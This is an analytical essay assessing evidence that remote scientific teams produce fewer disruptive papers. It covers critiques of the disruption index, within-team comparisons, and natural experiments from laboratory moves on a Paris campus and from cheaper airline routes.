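The regressions also grew, from 49,199 scientists and 26,907 papers in the early version to 7.7 million scientists and 13.7 million papers in the accepted one. The early version used each paper's percentile on the disruption index, D. Lin and colleagues reported that moving a two-person team from remote to local raised that percentile as much as cutting a remote team from five people to two. The accepted version measures whether D is above zero. With full controls, being remote lowers the probability of this by 0.9 percentage points, and each additional team member lowers it by 1.5. The estimated effect of distance fell from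 that of three team members to less than that of one. The change in measure may explain part of the drop, but team size apparently matters more for disruption than distance does.

The early version included an analysis, later dropped, of 262 papers with links to GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. When a core contributor proposed a change, the first reply took an average of 17.4 hours in on-site teams and 21.1 hours in remote teams. On-site teams also kept less regular hours. This is rare direct evidence of how the teams communicated, though software projects may not be typical of science.

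### Does distance cause the gap?

Lin and colleagues considered several other explanations for the penalty, including team size, expertise, age and weak ties, but it remained after they controlled for all of these. Remote authors, for example, had been publishing for longer (11.8 years on average against 9.6), and disruption declines over a career. To address selection, they pointed out that the same scientist takes on different roles in the two settings, and that the penalty remains with author fixed effects. They concluded that individual differences "cannot fully explain" the gap, which is reasonable, though for patents individual differences explain most of it.

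Their checks do much less to rule out differences between projects. Axios' *Remote collaborators don't generate as many breakthrough scientific ideas* reports the science journalist John Timmer's suggestion that scientists pursuing a new idea may prefer to start with experimental methods they already know. They would then have less need for a distant specialist.

For example, a laboratory might discover an unusual property in one material and publish a disruptive on-site paper. Laboratories in other cities then ask to collaborate, and together they test 12 more materials. These later, remote papers are much less disruptive because the discovery was made before the remote partners joined, not because of distance. Neither author fixed effects nor controls for field and team size would remove this kind of gap.

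Wu told Wright that remote teams tend to use their specialised knowledge to test an idea that someone has already published. Lin and colleagues think this happens because distance makes it hard to develop a vague idea together. It could also happen because researchers sensibly look for distant partners once they know what they need. Both explanations predict fewer disruptive papers and less conceptual work in remote teams, so it is hard to tell from publication records which is right.

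The two explanations have different practical implications. If distance gets in the way of thinking, bringing a remote team together should produce better ideas. If people choose remote partners for follow-up work, moving everyone to one city would mostly make that work more expensive.

### Is the gap large enough to act on?

Although his study of laser builders helped establish the importance of tacit knowledge, Harry Collins told Science Media Centre Spain that the difference between 28% and 22% was "embarrassingly small" for so much effort, and too small to act on. His objection is stronger for the controlled difference, which is less than a sixth as large.

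A 0.9-percentage-point lower chance of a disruptive paper should matter little to two researchers deciding whether to work together, since almost any difference in how well their skills match would outweigh it. But small effects add up across a country's whole research system. If about a third of the 14.5 million scored papers were remote, and distance caused the whole gap that remains after controls, it would have prevented roughly 40,000 disruptive papers over 60 years. Most papers that count as disruptive are far less important than the one on the structure of DNA, though, and we don't know whether the loss is any larger among the few that are comparable.

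Others were more impressed. The sociologist James Evans, who has collaborated with Wu, told Axios that the study showed "a huge premium" for creativity on site. Roberta Sinatra, a computational social scientist at the University of Copenhagen, told Wright that funders were not necessarily right to encourage collaboration across institutions and countries. Wu argued for more open immigration policies, so that talented young scientists could stay near the people they learn from. Lin and colleagues advise managers to use on-site teams for projects that aim at disruption, and want governments to invest in cheaper travel and in affordable housing near research clusters.

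There may be good reasons for all of these policies, but a penalty of 3% to 4% is a weak one. Moving a research group or turning down a well-matched foreign partner has large downsides, and distant collaborations attract more citations in the same data. The finding on junior researchers better supports Wu's case for immigration, since people early in their careers seem to lose most by being far away.

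Collins regards face-to-face encounters as vital to science, but argues that people can get enough of them without living in the same city. The roughly 1,250 scientists whose work on detecting gravitational waves led to a Nobel Prize were scattered around the world. They met a few times a year for many years, which Collins believes was enough to develop a shared language for the new science. Yiling Lin seems to agree at least in part, having told Physics World that projects need funding for frequent in-person meetings. The study can't show how well such meetings work, because its records don't distinguish a remote team that met every month from one that never met.

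Collins also distrusts citations as evidence about knowledge. Scientists cite each other to curry favour or impress referees, and many add references out of habit to make a paper look scholarly. Such citations would mostly add noise and make a real gap harder to see if on-site and remote teams attracted them equally. They could create a false gap if the two kinds of team had different citing habits. The disruption index depends partly on how many references a paper contains, and Lin and colleagues did not control for that number.

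## Whether the disruption index can detect breakthroughs

If remote teams cite more earlier work than on-site teams do, longer reference lists rather than weaker ideas could partly explain why Lin and colleagues found remote teams' papers less disruptive.

### Why a longer reference list lowers D

The invented paper from earlier has 5 references and a D of 0.20. Of the 100 later papers that cited it, 30 also cited at least one of its references. Another 100 papers cited at least one of the references but not the paper itself.

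Now suppose the authors had written up the same idea with 30 references. Anyone who cites the paper is now more likely to cite one of its references too, because there are more of them. Say 60 of the 100 citing papers do so, which leaves 40 that don't. More papers will also cite something on the list without citing the paper itself, say 500 of them. Then

D = (40 − 60) / (40 + 60 + 500) = −20 / 600 = −0.03.

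The paper no longer counts as disruptive, though the idea is the same and just as many people used it.

D turned negative because 30 more of the citing papers now also cite at least one of the references. The 400 extra papers that cite only the references pull D towards zero without changing its sign, so they don't affect the results of Lin and colleagues, who count papers with D above zero. But a paper can still drop out of that count because it cites more references.

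Reference lists vary greatly in length. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) point out that Watson and Crick's DNA paper, with a D of 0.96, cited 6 earlier works. The human genome paper, which scores just below zero, cited 452.

Across about 47 million papers, Huang and Xie found that mean D fell steeply as reference lists got longer, turned negative at about 11 references and reached its lowest point at around 30, after which it stayed close to zero. They also shuffled the citations at random, leaving each paper with almost exactly as many references and citations as before. Shuffling removes any real information about disruption, yet D still fell about 85% as much as in the real data.

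In the shuffled data, though, mean D never dropped below zero, because later papers no longer tended to cite a paper together with its sources. So mean D moves towards zero mostly for arithmetic reasons, but it turns negative partly because of how researchers actually cite. Some of that change may be informative, since a paper with a long reference list may well build more closely on earlier work.

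### Testing D against recognised discoveries

Huang and Xie studied team size, not distance. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, who also co-wrote the remote-team study, reported with two other colleagues that small teams are more disruptive than large ones. Huang and Xie found the same pattern in the raw scores, but also that larger teams cite more references. They randomly deleted references from the larger teams' papers until the distribution of reference counts matched that of single-author papers, and recalculated D. In the recalculated scores, disruption rose with team size, whether they counted citations over two years, 30 years or without limit. They treat this as a diagnostic check rather than a causal estimate, because deleting references also changes which earlier works a paper is compared with.

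They then designed an index without the built-in penalty for long lists. It takes one reference at a time, calculates D as if the paper had cited nothing else, and averages the results. In the invented example, suppose that 8 of the 100 citing papers also cite a given reference, and 20 other papers cite that reference alone. The score for that reference is

(92 − 8) / (92 + 8 + 20) = 84 / 120 = 0.70.

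If every reference is like this one, the average is 0.70 whether the paper has 5 references or 30.

Huang and Xie used the six lists of recognised papers described earlier to test whether either index can pick out breakthroughs. They summarised the results with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen recognised paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 1 means that the index always ranks the recognised paper higher, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

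| Recognised papers | AUC of D | AUC of the one-reference index |
|---|---|---|
| Turing Award | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Nobel Prize | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Lasker Awards | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Test of Time awards (computer science) | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| *Physical Review* Milestones | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| *Science* Breakthroughs of the Year | 0.26 | 0.95 |

D identifies Nobel Prize papers and Turing Award papers moderately well, though only 38 of the Turing papers were eligible. But in about three out of four pairs, a *Science* Breakthrough of the Year has a lower D than an ordinary paper. A low D is therefore weak evidence that a paper was not a breakthrough. D may still measure displacement, because experts also honour work that extends what came before, as the human genome paper did.

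The one-reference index gives higher scores to papers with more citations, which makes its results less impressive than they look. Suppose that 8% of the papers citing a paper also cite the reference, and that 20 other papers cite only the reference. The score is 0.47 with 25 citing papers and 0.82 with 1,000, even though the same share of them cite the reference. Prize-winning papers usually have many citations, so they may score highly mostly for that reason. Huang and Xie showed that reference count alone could not separate the recognised papers from the others (its AUC ranged from 0.31 to 0.65), but they reported no such check for citation count. They also compared the recognised papers with all other papers, not with papers from the same field and year. Their evidence that D misses many breakthroughs is therefore stronger than their evidence that the new index measures disruption.

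### Growing reference lists

Citation inflation also distorts comparisons across decades. Researchers publish more papers every year, and each paper cites more. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023) reports that the average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. Remote collaboration became more common over the same period, so unless a study adjusts carefully for publication date, remote papers will look less disruptive partly because they are newer. Lin and colleagues adjusted only for whether a paper appeared after 2000, but reference lists and remote collaboration grew both before and after that date.

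Petersen and colleagues also compared two article formats in *PNAS*, which began offering a longer, online-only format called PNAS Plus in 2011. Among 18,644 articles from 2011 to 2015, the longer ones had 39% more references on average but similar team sizes and citation counts. Their D scores were slightly closer to zero, and the difference in reference counts accounted for the whole gap. Authors chose the format themselves, so the two groups may differ in other ways. The analysis also ignored the sign of D, so it is good evidence that long reference lists move D closer to zero, but not that they make it negative.

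Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that using only the sign of D avoids the shrinking, but they argue that other changes in citing habits can still distort the sign. For example, when researchers follow up their own paper, they often cite both the paper and its sources. Each follow-up like this makes the original look less disruptive. Larger teams have more people who might write one, and they are also more likely to be spread out.

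### Missing references

Databases sometimes record no references for a paper that has them. No later paper can then be counted as citing both that paper and its sources, so D equals 1, the maximum, once any paper cites it.

This problem is at the centre of a dispute over a 2023 *Nature* paper by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, which reported that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the mid-20th century. (Leahey is the sociologist who praised the remote-team study, and Funk helped to invent the index.) In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues found that the data included about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a D of exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had left them off the published charts of D's distribution. They checked random samples of papers and patents with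 a D of 1 and no recorded references, and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did cite earlier work. Such records were more common in the older data, and most of the decline for papers disappeared without them.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that disruption still declined. Using the critics' preferred database and leaving out every paper without references, they found that average disruption fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. Percentiles can exaggerate small changes, because most papers have a D very close to zero. But Park and colleagues also applied the critics' regression model to their original data and found that D itself fell by 0.082, about nine tenths of the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

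They also criticised SciSciNet, the database the critics had used for much of their analysis. About 20% of the items they could match to a more detailed catalogue were not research, and the sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 books by Dr. Seuss. Of the 100 papers the critics had checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, the commercial database behind the 2023 study, which had properly recorded the references for 45 of them.

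*Nature* published the critique in August 2026. The title given by VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, had softened from "hidden drivers" to "can partially drive", but VUB's announcement still said that almost the entire decline disappears. According to INSEAD, Park's business school, the journal published the reply the same day. Park and colleagues point to other studies that found a decline using measures without citations, such as text analysis, so the decline may well be real even if D exaggerates it.

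The remote penalty doesn't depend on who is right about the decline, because we can compare on-site and remote papers from the same year. Missing references could still distort it. Lin and colleagues used Microsoft Academic Graph, the database from which SciSciNet was built. Any cited paper in their sample with no recorded references would count as disruptive. On-site papers tend to be older, so such errors would probably make on-site teams look more disruptive. But Lin and colleagues required an affiliation for every author, which may have removed many of the worst records.

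### What a share of disruptive papers can mean

Even with complete records, the share of papers with D above zero can be hard to interpret. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, note that three citing papers can be enough to put a paper above zero. If two of them cite none of the paper's references, the third cites at least one, and no other paper cites those references, D is 0.33.

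Larrègue and Gingras also reanalysed data from a 2026 study of scientists' ages and ranked countries by their share of papers with D above zero. Iraq came first with 57.5%, followed by Nigeria with 56%. India had 34.3% and China 26.9%. The ten highest-scoring countries had published an average of 1,836 papers each, compared with 27,196 for the ten lowest. Larrègue and Gingras don't think this reflects an unusual rate of breakthroughs in Iraq. They suggest that the scores may reflect citing habits in small or underfunded research systems, or authors replacing internationally known references with local ones.

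If they are right, citation habits alone could produce a remote penalty. For example, a researcher in Baghdad might cite mostly regional work in papers with local colleagues, and better-known international work in papers with a partner in London. Later authors who cite the remote papers are more likely to cite the international work as well, so the remote papers will tend to have a lower D. Author fixed effects wouldn't remove this difference, because the same person cites differently in the two settings. They also wouldn't remove the effect of reference count if people cite more when they work with distant partners.

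### How much of the remote penalty survives

Lin and colleagues did not control for reference count, and Huang and Xie did not study distance. Yu, Rahwan and Jia (2025), in *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition*, come closer to a direct test by examining how disruption varies with the distance between co-authors. They used 9.9 million papers from Web of Science and 19.9 million from SciSciNet. In Web of Science, they graded distance from 0, for authors in the same department, to 5, for authors in different countries. Their version of D leaves out later papers that cite a paper's references but not the paper itself, so those papers can't enlarge the denominator and shrink D.

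They were mainly interested in what they call knowledge independence, the extent to which a paper's references do not cite one another. A paper with 10 references, 7 of which cite none of the others and 3 of which cite at least one, scores (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4. When the references come from one closely connected literature, people who cite the paper probably know that literature and cite parts of it too. When the references come from separate literatures, later authors are less likely to cite them, so D is higher.

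The table shows the change in disruption, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation increase in distance. Every row controls for discipline and exact publication year, which is a much finer adjustment than a single split at 2000.

| Also controlling for | Web of Science | SciSciNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −0.057 | −0.043 |
| Team size | −0.057 | −0.041 |
| Reference count | −0.049 | −0.032 |
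| Knowledge independence | −0.032 | −0.024 |
| All of their controls | −0.023 | −0.015 |

Controlling for reference count weakens the link between distance and disruption by 15% in one database and 26% in the other. Papers with longer reference lists tend to score lower on disruption, so this implies that distant teams cite more, though Yu and colleagues don't report how much more. The bias that Huang and Xie found for large teams therefore seems to affect distant teams too, but most of the link remains. If the remote-team study's penalty of 0.9 percentage points shrank by the same proportions, it would be 0.7 or 0.8 points.

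That is only a rough guide, because Yu and colleagues assumed that each extra reference has the same effect, whereas Huang and Xie found that D falls steeply over the first few references and then levels off. Some of the bias may therefore remain. Yu and colleagues also didn't compare papers by the same author with each other. Controlling for team size made little difference, which is some evidence against the idea that distant teams score lower mainly because they are larger.

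Knowledge independence accounts for more of the link, about 45% in both databases. It's unclear whether that part is measurement error. Distant collaborators may find it easier to work from a literature they all know, and so combine fewer unconnected ideas. In that case, distance does reduce disruption, and controlling for knowledge independence hides some of the harm. But a longer reference list gives each reference more chances to cite another one, so the measure could partly reflect reference count again. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues found that knowledge independence goes with higher disruption even among papers with similar numbers of references.

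Some of the evidence for a remote penalty doesn't use D, so reference counts can't explain it. But the figures on new scientific concepts have no controls, and the figures on authors' roles show how teams divide their work rather than whether it leads to a breakthrough. Distant teams also have higher citation counts, which don't depend on a paper's own references either.

None of these studies compares on-site and remote papers by the same authors, from the same year and with the same number of references. Researchers could make that comparison with existing data, and it would show how much of the penalty comes from reference lists. They could also add the missing controls to the analysis of new concepts. Repeating the comparison with the one-reference index would be less decisive, because distant teams' papers get more citations, which raise that index. Remote teams might therefore score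 higher even if distance did not improve their ideas.

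## Teams whose members moved apart, and the reversal after 2010

*Disrupting Science* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) makes part of that comparison. It compared papers by exactly the same authors before and after one of them changed institution, adjusting for field and exact publication year. It found a remote penalty over the whole period, but the penalty faded around 2010 and then seemed to turn into an advantage. Frey also co-wrote the 2023 *Nature* study, which reports that the penalty continued after 2000.

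### Following the same authors

Chen and colleagues used Microsoft Academic Graph, as Lin and colleagues did, and treated every distinct set of co-authors as a team, so a team's size never changes. If three chemists publish together in 2004 and 2007, both papers belong to the same team, but a 2008 paper with a fourth author belongs to a new one. The sample covers about 12.9 million teams that published between 1961 and 2020. It leaves out the social sciences and humanities, where publication is so slow that an author's address may not show where they did the work.

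A team counts as remote (the paper's term is "distributed") if at least one author belongs to a different institution from the others. The team from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon, which was on-site under the city definition, is remote here. A team's output in a given year counts as disruptive if its average disruption index falls in the top tenth of all scores in the sample. This is stricter than requiring a score above zero, which about a quarter of papers have.

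The table shows how many percentage points remote teams fall below on-site teams.

| Comparison | Remote penalty |
|---|---|
| All teams, no adjustment | 5.3 |
| Teams in the same field and year | 2.0 |
| The same team before and after a change | 0.6 |
| The same, also adjusting for how long the team has published together | 0.4 |

About 10% of teams' output is disruptive, so a penalty of 0.6 points means a fall to roughly 9.4%. In relative terms, this is close to the 3% to 4% that Lin and colleagues found with all their controls. The working paper's introduction and a VoxEU column by the same authors, *Disrupting science*, both give the effect of a team splitting up as about 2 points, but that figure comes from comparing different teams. Most of the difference disappears when each team is compared only with itself, which suggests that it mainly reflects who works remotely.

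The last row matters because teams change as they age. Each extra year in which a team publishes makes it 2.1 points more likely to be remote and 0.9 points less likely to be disruptive. Disruption may decline because a new team starts with its best idea and then follows it up. Adjusting for age removes about a third of the within-team penalty.

Chen and colleagues also tracked teams year by year. Before a split, teams that would later separate did not differ clearly from the rest. In the year of the split, their chance of disruptive work was 0.9 points lower. It was 0.4 points lower a year later and 0.1 points higher the year after that, but random variation could easily explain both differences. It was 2.1 points lower in the third year and 2.7 points lower in the fourth.

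They describe this as a persistent decline, though the yearly estimates are too uneven to show that clearly. The fourth-year estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from just below zero to a loss of about 5 points. A delay would make sense if teams spent the first years publishing ideas they had while still together, and the harm appeared once those ideas ran out. That would fit the view that distance mainly affects how people conceive research. But it wouldn't explain the immediate drop, and the yearly estimates don't adjust for the ageing of teams, which could account for some of the later decline.

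The design is clearly better than comparing different teams, but people don't move at random. Chen and colleagues suggest that many moves have personal causes, such as a partner finding a job in another city. They found no sign that disruptive work in the two years before or after predicted that a team would be remote, which makes it less likely that success causes teams to split. This check doesn't account for changes that come with the move itself, such as a new career stage.

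The average penalty persists under several other definitions. It is 0.6 points when a team's work has to be in the top tenth for its own field and year, and 0.1 points when it has to be in the top hundredth overall, where the base rate is only 1%. In computer science, mathematics and engineering it is 1.1 points. As a further check, Chen and colleagues fit a logit model and interpret its coefficient of −0.152 as a fall of 15 percentage points, which is more than the whole base rate of 10%. Logit coefficients normally measure changes in log odds, so this one implies that the odds fall by about 14%, which would lower the probability from 10% to about 8.7%.

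Teams also received about 6% fewer citations after they became remote. Lin and colleagues found that papers by more distant co-authors were cited more, but the study compared different teams with each other. The citation advantage of remote teams may therefore come from who joins them, which would make it a weaker argument for working at a distance than it seems.

### The result by period

Chen and colleagues then estimated the effect separately for different periods. Remote teams did significantly worse before 1990, in the 1990s and in the 2000s. The estimate for the 2010s is slightly positive but not statistically significant, while the estimate from 2015 onward is positive and significant. The paper reports these results only on a chart, whose scale runs from −3 to +1 percentage points, so the advantage after 2015 is probably at most about 1 point.

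The evidence that long-distance teams have an advantage starts in 2015, so it rests on the last six years of a 60-year sample. The University of Oxford dated the change to 2010 when it announced the finding, under a headline stating that long-distance collaboration makes breakthroughs more likely.

The paper also leaves unclear whether the chart compares each team with itself or compares different teams. If it compares different teams, the reversal could reflect a change in who works remotely. For example, strong researchers may have become more willing to keep up distant collaborations. If it compares each team with itself, selection is less of a worry, but the estimate depends on far fewer teams.

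### Did better tools cause it?

Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to better tools for working remotely. Skype and Dropbox spread in the 2000s, but many others came later: Trello in 2011, Zoom and Google Drive in 2012, Slack in 2013, Overleaf (for writing papers together) in 2014 and Microsoft Teams in 2017. The timing fits this explanation, but many other things changed in the same decade, and Chen and colleagues had no data on which teams used which tools.

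They looked for indirect evidence in broadband. If communication problems cause the penalty, it should be smaller for teams in countries with better connections. They took the average number of broadband subscriptions per person in the co-authors' countries and tested whether the penalty varied with it. The estimated effect of being remote, in percentage points, was

−1.0 + 1.6 × (subscriptions per person).

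The penalty is about 0.7 points at the sample average of 0.167 subscriptions per person, and almost exactly zero at 0.617, the highest level in the data. So even if the estimate is right, it can explain why the penalty would disappear, but not why remote teams would overtake on-site ones.

The estimate of 1.6 is also weak. Its standard error is about 1.0, so it is significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. Broadband also spread over time in most countries, so the estimate could reflect anything else that changed the penalty over the same years. On-site teams also did better where there was more broadband. Chen and colleagues attribute this to easier access to information and to outside colleagues, which is plausible, but it means broadband measures more than how well a remote team can talk.

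They suggest that remote teams have gained an advantage because each member can draw on a different local network. Someone who moves to a new department presents the team's work there, hears objections and picks up ideas. According to this theory, poor communication used to keep most of those objections and ideas from reaching the other members. Frey told the University of Oxford that better tools may now be multiplying the benefits of chance encounters at several institutions.

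They tested this using the Times Higher Education university rankings. Before 2010, remote teams did no better when a move raised the average ranking of their members' universities. After 2010, the estimate for these teams was 2.8 points higher, with a standard error of about 1.1. This result is statistically stronger than the broadband one. But the regression has no separate term for remote teams in general after 2010. If remote teams improved wherever their members went, part of that improvement would look like a benefit of moving somewhere better. Only about 1,200 of the 19,928 institutions in the sample have a ranking. Also, scientists who get hired by better universities may already be doing unusually well.

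If the theory is right, physical proximity would still matter, because remote teams would be benefiting from the people their members meet in person. VoxEU describes local and digital networks as complements for this reason, and cautions against concluding that face-to-face contact no longer matters.

### The conflict with the *Nature* study

In June 2022, less than two months after the working paper, Frey, Lin and Wu posted the first version of their study. They listed almost the same new tools, from Trello to Microsoft Teams, and concluded that remote teams were still less likely to produce disruptive ideas. In the version that *Nature* accepted, they thank Giorgio Presidente for comments but don't cite *Disrupting Science* or discuss the reversal.

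The two sets of numbers conflict less than the two conclusions do. Lin and colleagues estimated a single penalty of 0.8 points for all the years after 2000. If the true penalty was 1.6 points in the 2000s and zero in the 2010s, and each decade supplied half of the papers, the average would be 0.8. If the penalty was 2 points in the 2000s, the same average would allow an advantage of 0.4 points in the 2010s. Because Lin and colleagues split the data at 2000, their estimate can't show whether anything changed in 2010 or 2015.

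The *Nature* estimate may also exaggerate the recent penalty, because it doesn't adjust for the exact year of publication, whereas Chen and colleagues compared teams within the same year. Yu and colleagues still found a penalty after adjusting for the exact year, but they reported a single result for their whole sample, which doesn't show how the penalty changed over time.

The choice of cut-off for the disruption index could matter more. The working paper's main measure uses the same cut-off for every year, and the share of papers that meet it has fallen over time, which shrinks any gap measured in percentage points. If 20% of on-site teams and 16% of remote teams met the cut-off in one decade, and 5% and 4% did in a later one, the gap would fall from 4 points to 1, though remote teams were a fifth less likely to meet it both times. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from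 the falling share, although that can't turn a penalty into an advantage. Using the top tenth of papers within each field and year would avoid the problem, but Chen and colleagues reported that measure only for the average penalty, not for the trend.

The studies also differ in how they classify two researchers at neighbouring universities, whom the working paper counts as a remote team and the *Nature* study counts as an on-site one. Such a pair can meet every week while drawing on two departments, so they may get the benefits of a remote team with few of the drawbacks. Counting these pairs as remote could easily make the working paper's results more favourable to remote teams overall. But it could explain a reversal only if these local partnerships became more common or more productive after 2010, and neither study reports whether they did.

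The within-team comparison also relies on a small share of teams. Only 13% published in more than one year, and of those, only the ones that changed between on-site and remote work give direct evidence of the effect of changing. Teams that keep publishing with exactly the same authors are probably more settled than most. The largest losses came three and four years after a split, but a team that separated in 2018 had only two more years in the data. If the period estimates do compare teams with themselves, those for the late 2010s would also miss some of the years when most harm seems to occur.

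The most serious doubt is that a paper from 2019 had little time to collect citations before the data ended, and a score based on a few citations is unstable. Suppose three later papers cite it but none of its references, and 20 other papers cite only the references. Its score is 3/23, or 0.13. If one of the three had also cited a reference, the score would have been 1/23, or 0.04.

Chen and colleagues point out that comparing papers from the same year deals with the general lack of time to collect citations. But it doesn't help if remote papers collect citations faster. Early citations reduce the weight of the references' own citations in the formula, so a paper whose citers mostly don't cite its references gets a higher score and is more likely to reach the top tenth. This is a real possibility because Lin and colleagues found that distant teams had higher early citation counts, though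 their own measure avoids this bias by using only the sign of the score. Citations fall after a team splits, however, which suggests that the bias might run the other way when we compare a team with itself before and after the split.

The evidence that the penalty shrank is therefore stronger than the evidence that it became an advantage. Both studies found a smaller penalty in later papers, even though they used different definitions. The advantage appears in only one analysis, which covers the years with the least reliable scores.

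The working paper doesn't seem to have a later version that would settle this. The Oxford Martin School's page for the paper by Chen and colleagues gives only the April 2022 version. EconPapers' *Details about Giorgio Presidente*, a publication list last updated in October 2025, includes several other working papers that became journal articles, but it is incomplete and omits even the original version of this one. Even papers from 2020 have now had about six years to collect citations, so a researcher could repeat the analysis using each paper's first five years of citations. If remote teams still did better after 2015, the reversal would be much harder to dismiss.

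## How laboratory moves and cheap flights changed who worked together

Chen and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of distance from the effect of whatever led someone to change jobs. Cheap air fares and laboratory moves forced by asbestos are cleaner tests, because they changed how easily scientists could meet for reasons that had little to do with their research. Studies of these events don't use the disruption index, and they provide more evidence about who works together than about breakthroughs. But they are some of the best evidence on whether distance itself matters.

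### New neighbours on a Paris campus

*Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2017) studies what happens when laboratories become or stop being neighbours. It uses laboratory moves on the Jussieu campus in Paris, which houses the Université Pierre et Marie Curie and was built with a great deal of asbestos. After a 1996 report on the cancer risks of asbestos, the French government banned it from public buildings, and from 1997 a separate public body emptied and cleaned the campus one section at a time. Laboratories moved in five large waves over 17 years, often at short notice and with little say over where they went.

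Before the moves, two Jussieu laboratories in the same building were 2.75 times as likely to publish together as two in different buildings. During the moves, they were 14% more likely to do so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the drop occurred because new neighbours needed time to start working together. The rest suggests that the university had previously put likely collaborators near each other, so simply comparing neighbours with more distant laboratories would have exaggerated the effect of being close.

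Catalini had records of 39,527 papers published between 1980 and 2010, and knew which building each laboratory occupied. The moves brought 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 pairs that had shared one. Catalini compared each pair before and after a move, then subtracted the change among other pairs over the same years. For example, if a pair's yearly chance of publishing together rose from 1% to 3% after they became neighbours, while the chance for other pairs rose from 1% to 1.5%, the estimated effect would be 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 percentage points.

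This comparison controls for anything permanent about a pair, such as a shared interest or influence with the administration. It would still mislead us if two laboratories had arranged to move in together because they were planning a joint project, but then we would expect their joint papers to start increasing before the move, and they didn't. Catalini acknowledges that the moves were not random, but they were much closer to random than ordinary decisions about office space.

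Sharing a building raised a pair's chance of publishing together in a given year by about 1.5 percentage points, a large effect given that the average chance across all pairs was 0.4%. Catalini summarises this as making collaboration 3.5 times more likely. A model of the number of joint papers gives a smaller estimate, about 2.5 times as many (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 4.3). The increase took two years or more to appear. The effects were roughly twice as large for laboratories on the same floor, which fits the Allen curve.

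If neighbours collaborate more because they can find each other more easily, the effect should be largest for laboratories that would otherwise never have come across each other. Catalini divided pairs of laboratories by how many keywords their earlier papers shared. Becoming neighbours raised the chance of collaboration by 1.8 points for pairs that shared few keywords and by 0.6 points for pairs that shared many. This is the expected pattern, but both estimates are imprecise and the difference between them could be due to chance.

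The new collaborations also seem to have displaced others. While a laboratory was away from its original location, the share of campus partners on its papers who came from other laboratories in its building rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the share from laboratories elsewhere on campus fell by 3.7 points. Overall, a larger share came from within the laboratory itself, perhaps because its new neighbours suited it less well than the ones it would have chosen. So the study does not show that moving laboratories around a campus increases the total amount of collaboration.

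### When neighbours were separated

Moving laboratories apart did not clearly reduce the number of papers they wrote together. Catalini takes this as evidence that people who already know each other can keep working together without sharing a building. In the study's theory, distance raises both search costs and execution costs. Execution costs come from meeting, coordinating and explaining complicated things once a project is under way. If they decided who worked together, moving apart should have undone the effect of moving together.

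But the estimate is too uncertain to show that separation was harmless. The model of the number of joint papers gives a fall of 36%, with a confidence interval from a fall of 66% to a rise of 18%. Another version, based only on whether a pair published together at all, gives a small increase. The effect may also differ between kinds of pairs. Laboratories with similar keywords became about 2 percentage points less likely to collaborate after separation, though this result is significant only at the 10% level. The effect is smaller and not significant when Catalini measures similarity by the literature the laboratories cite.

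The effects on topics were clearer. Five or more years after becoming neighbours, laboratories were 20% more similar in the references they cited, even excluding their joint papers. They seem to have influenced each other's independent work as well as their joint projects. Separated laboratories gradually drifted apart in topic, which could give them more unfamiliar ideas to combine if they meet again.

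Catalini also found that the quality of papers changed, as measured by citations. In years when a pair published together, new neighbours produced 0.43 more papers in the most cited quarter of their fields than they had before, while separated pairs produced 0.34 fewer. The gains came mainly from laboratories that had little in common beforehand. New neighbours also produced fewer papers in the second most cited quarter and possibly more in the least cited, so their results became more varied.

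Catalini argues that neighbours can try weaker ideas, because working together is easy for them, and can also put more effort into their best ones. This is plausible, but the analysis of quality uses only 1,221 observations, each covering one pair in one year. A paper can also be in the top quarter without being close to a breakthrough.

The campus is also small, with at most 450 metres between laboratories in the data, so separated colleagues could still walk over for a meeting. They lost mainly the chance of running into each other, so we need other evidence for scientists in different cities.

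### Cheaper flights between distant chemists

*How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé, 2018) studied what happened when Southwest Airlines, a low-cost American carrier, began flying between two places with universities. When Southwest arrived, average fares on a route fell by about 17% and passenger numbers rose by more than half. The length of journeys and the number of stops hardly changed, so the main difference was the price.

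The main sample consists of 758 pairs of chemistry professors who were at least 200 miles apart and wrote at least one paper together during the period. The average pair was about 1,200 miles apart and published one joint paper every nine or ten years. In the main model, their rate of joint publication rose by 66% (95% confidence interval 31% to 110%) after Southwest began flying between their cities. A simpler model gives an increase of about half, which is also the figure in *More Affordable Travel Alters Chemistry of Collaborations* (2018), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

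Airlines choose their routes, so Southwest might have been expanding into cities whose universities were growing anyway. Catalini and colleagues ran several checks for this:

- Joint papers did not increase in the year before the flights began.
- Routes that Southwest abandoned within two years had no effect.
- Controlling for departmental research budgets made no difference.
- There was no increase along the Northeast corridor, where scientists could already take the train, although this check involved only 31 pairs.

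The effect was also largest for the pairs who lived furthest apart, as we would expect if travel was the obstacle. Cheaper flights probably caused at least part of the increase.

The table converts the main estimates into percentage changes in joint papers. A scientist counts as "more productive" if they published more than their department's average, with papers in more influential journals given more weight.

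| Pairs of chemists | Number of pairs | Change in joint papers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 758 | +66% |
| Both more productive than their colleagues | 101 | +137% |
| One more productive | 403 | +76% |
| Neither more productive | 154 | +26% (not significant) |
| Less than 1,000 miles apart | 188 | +14% (not significant) |
| 1,000 to 2,000 miles apart | 392 | +66% |
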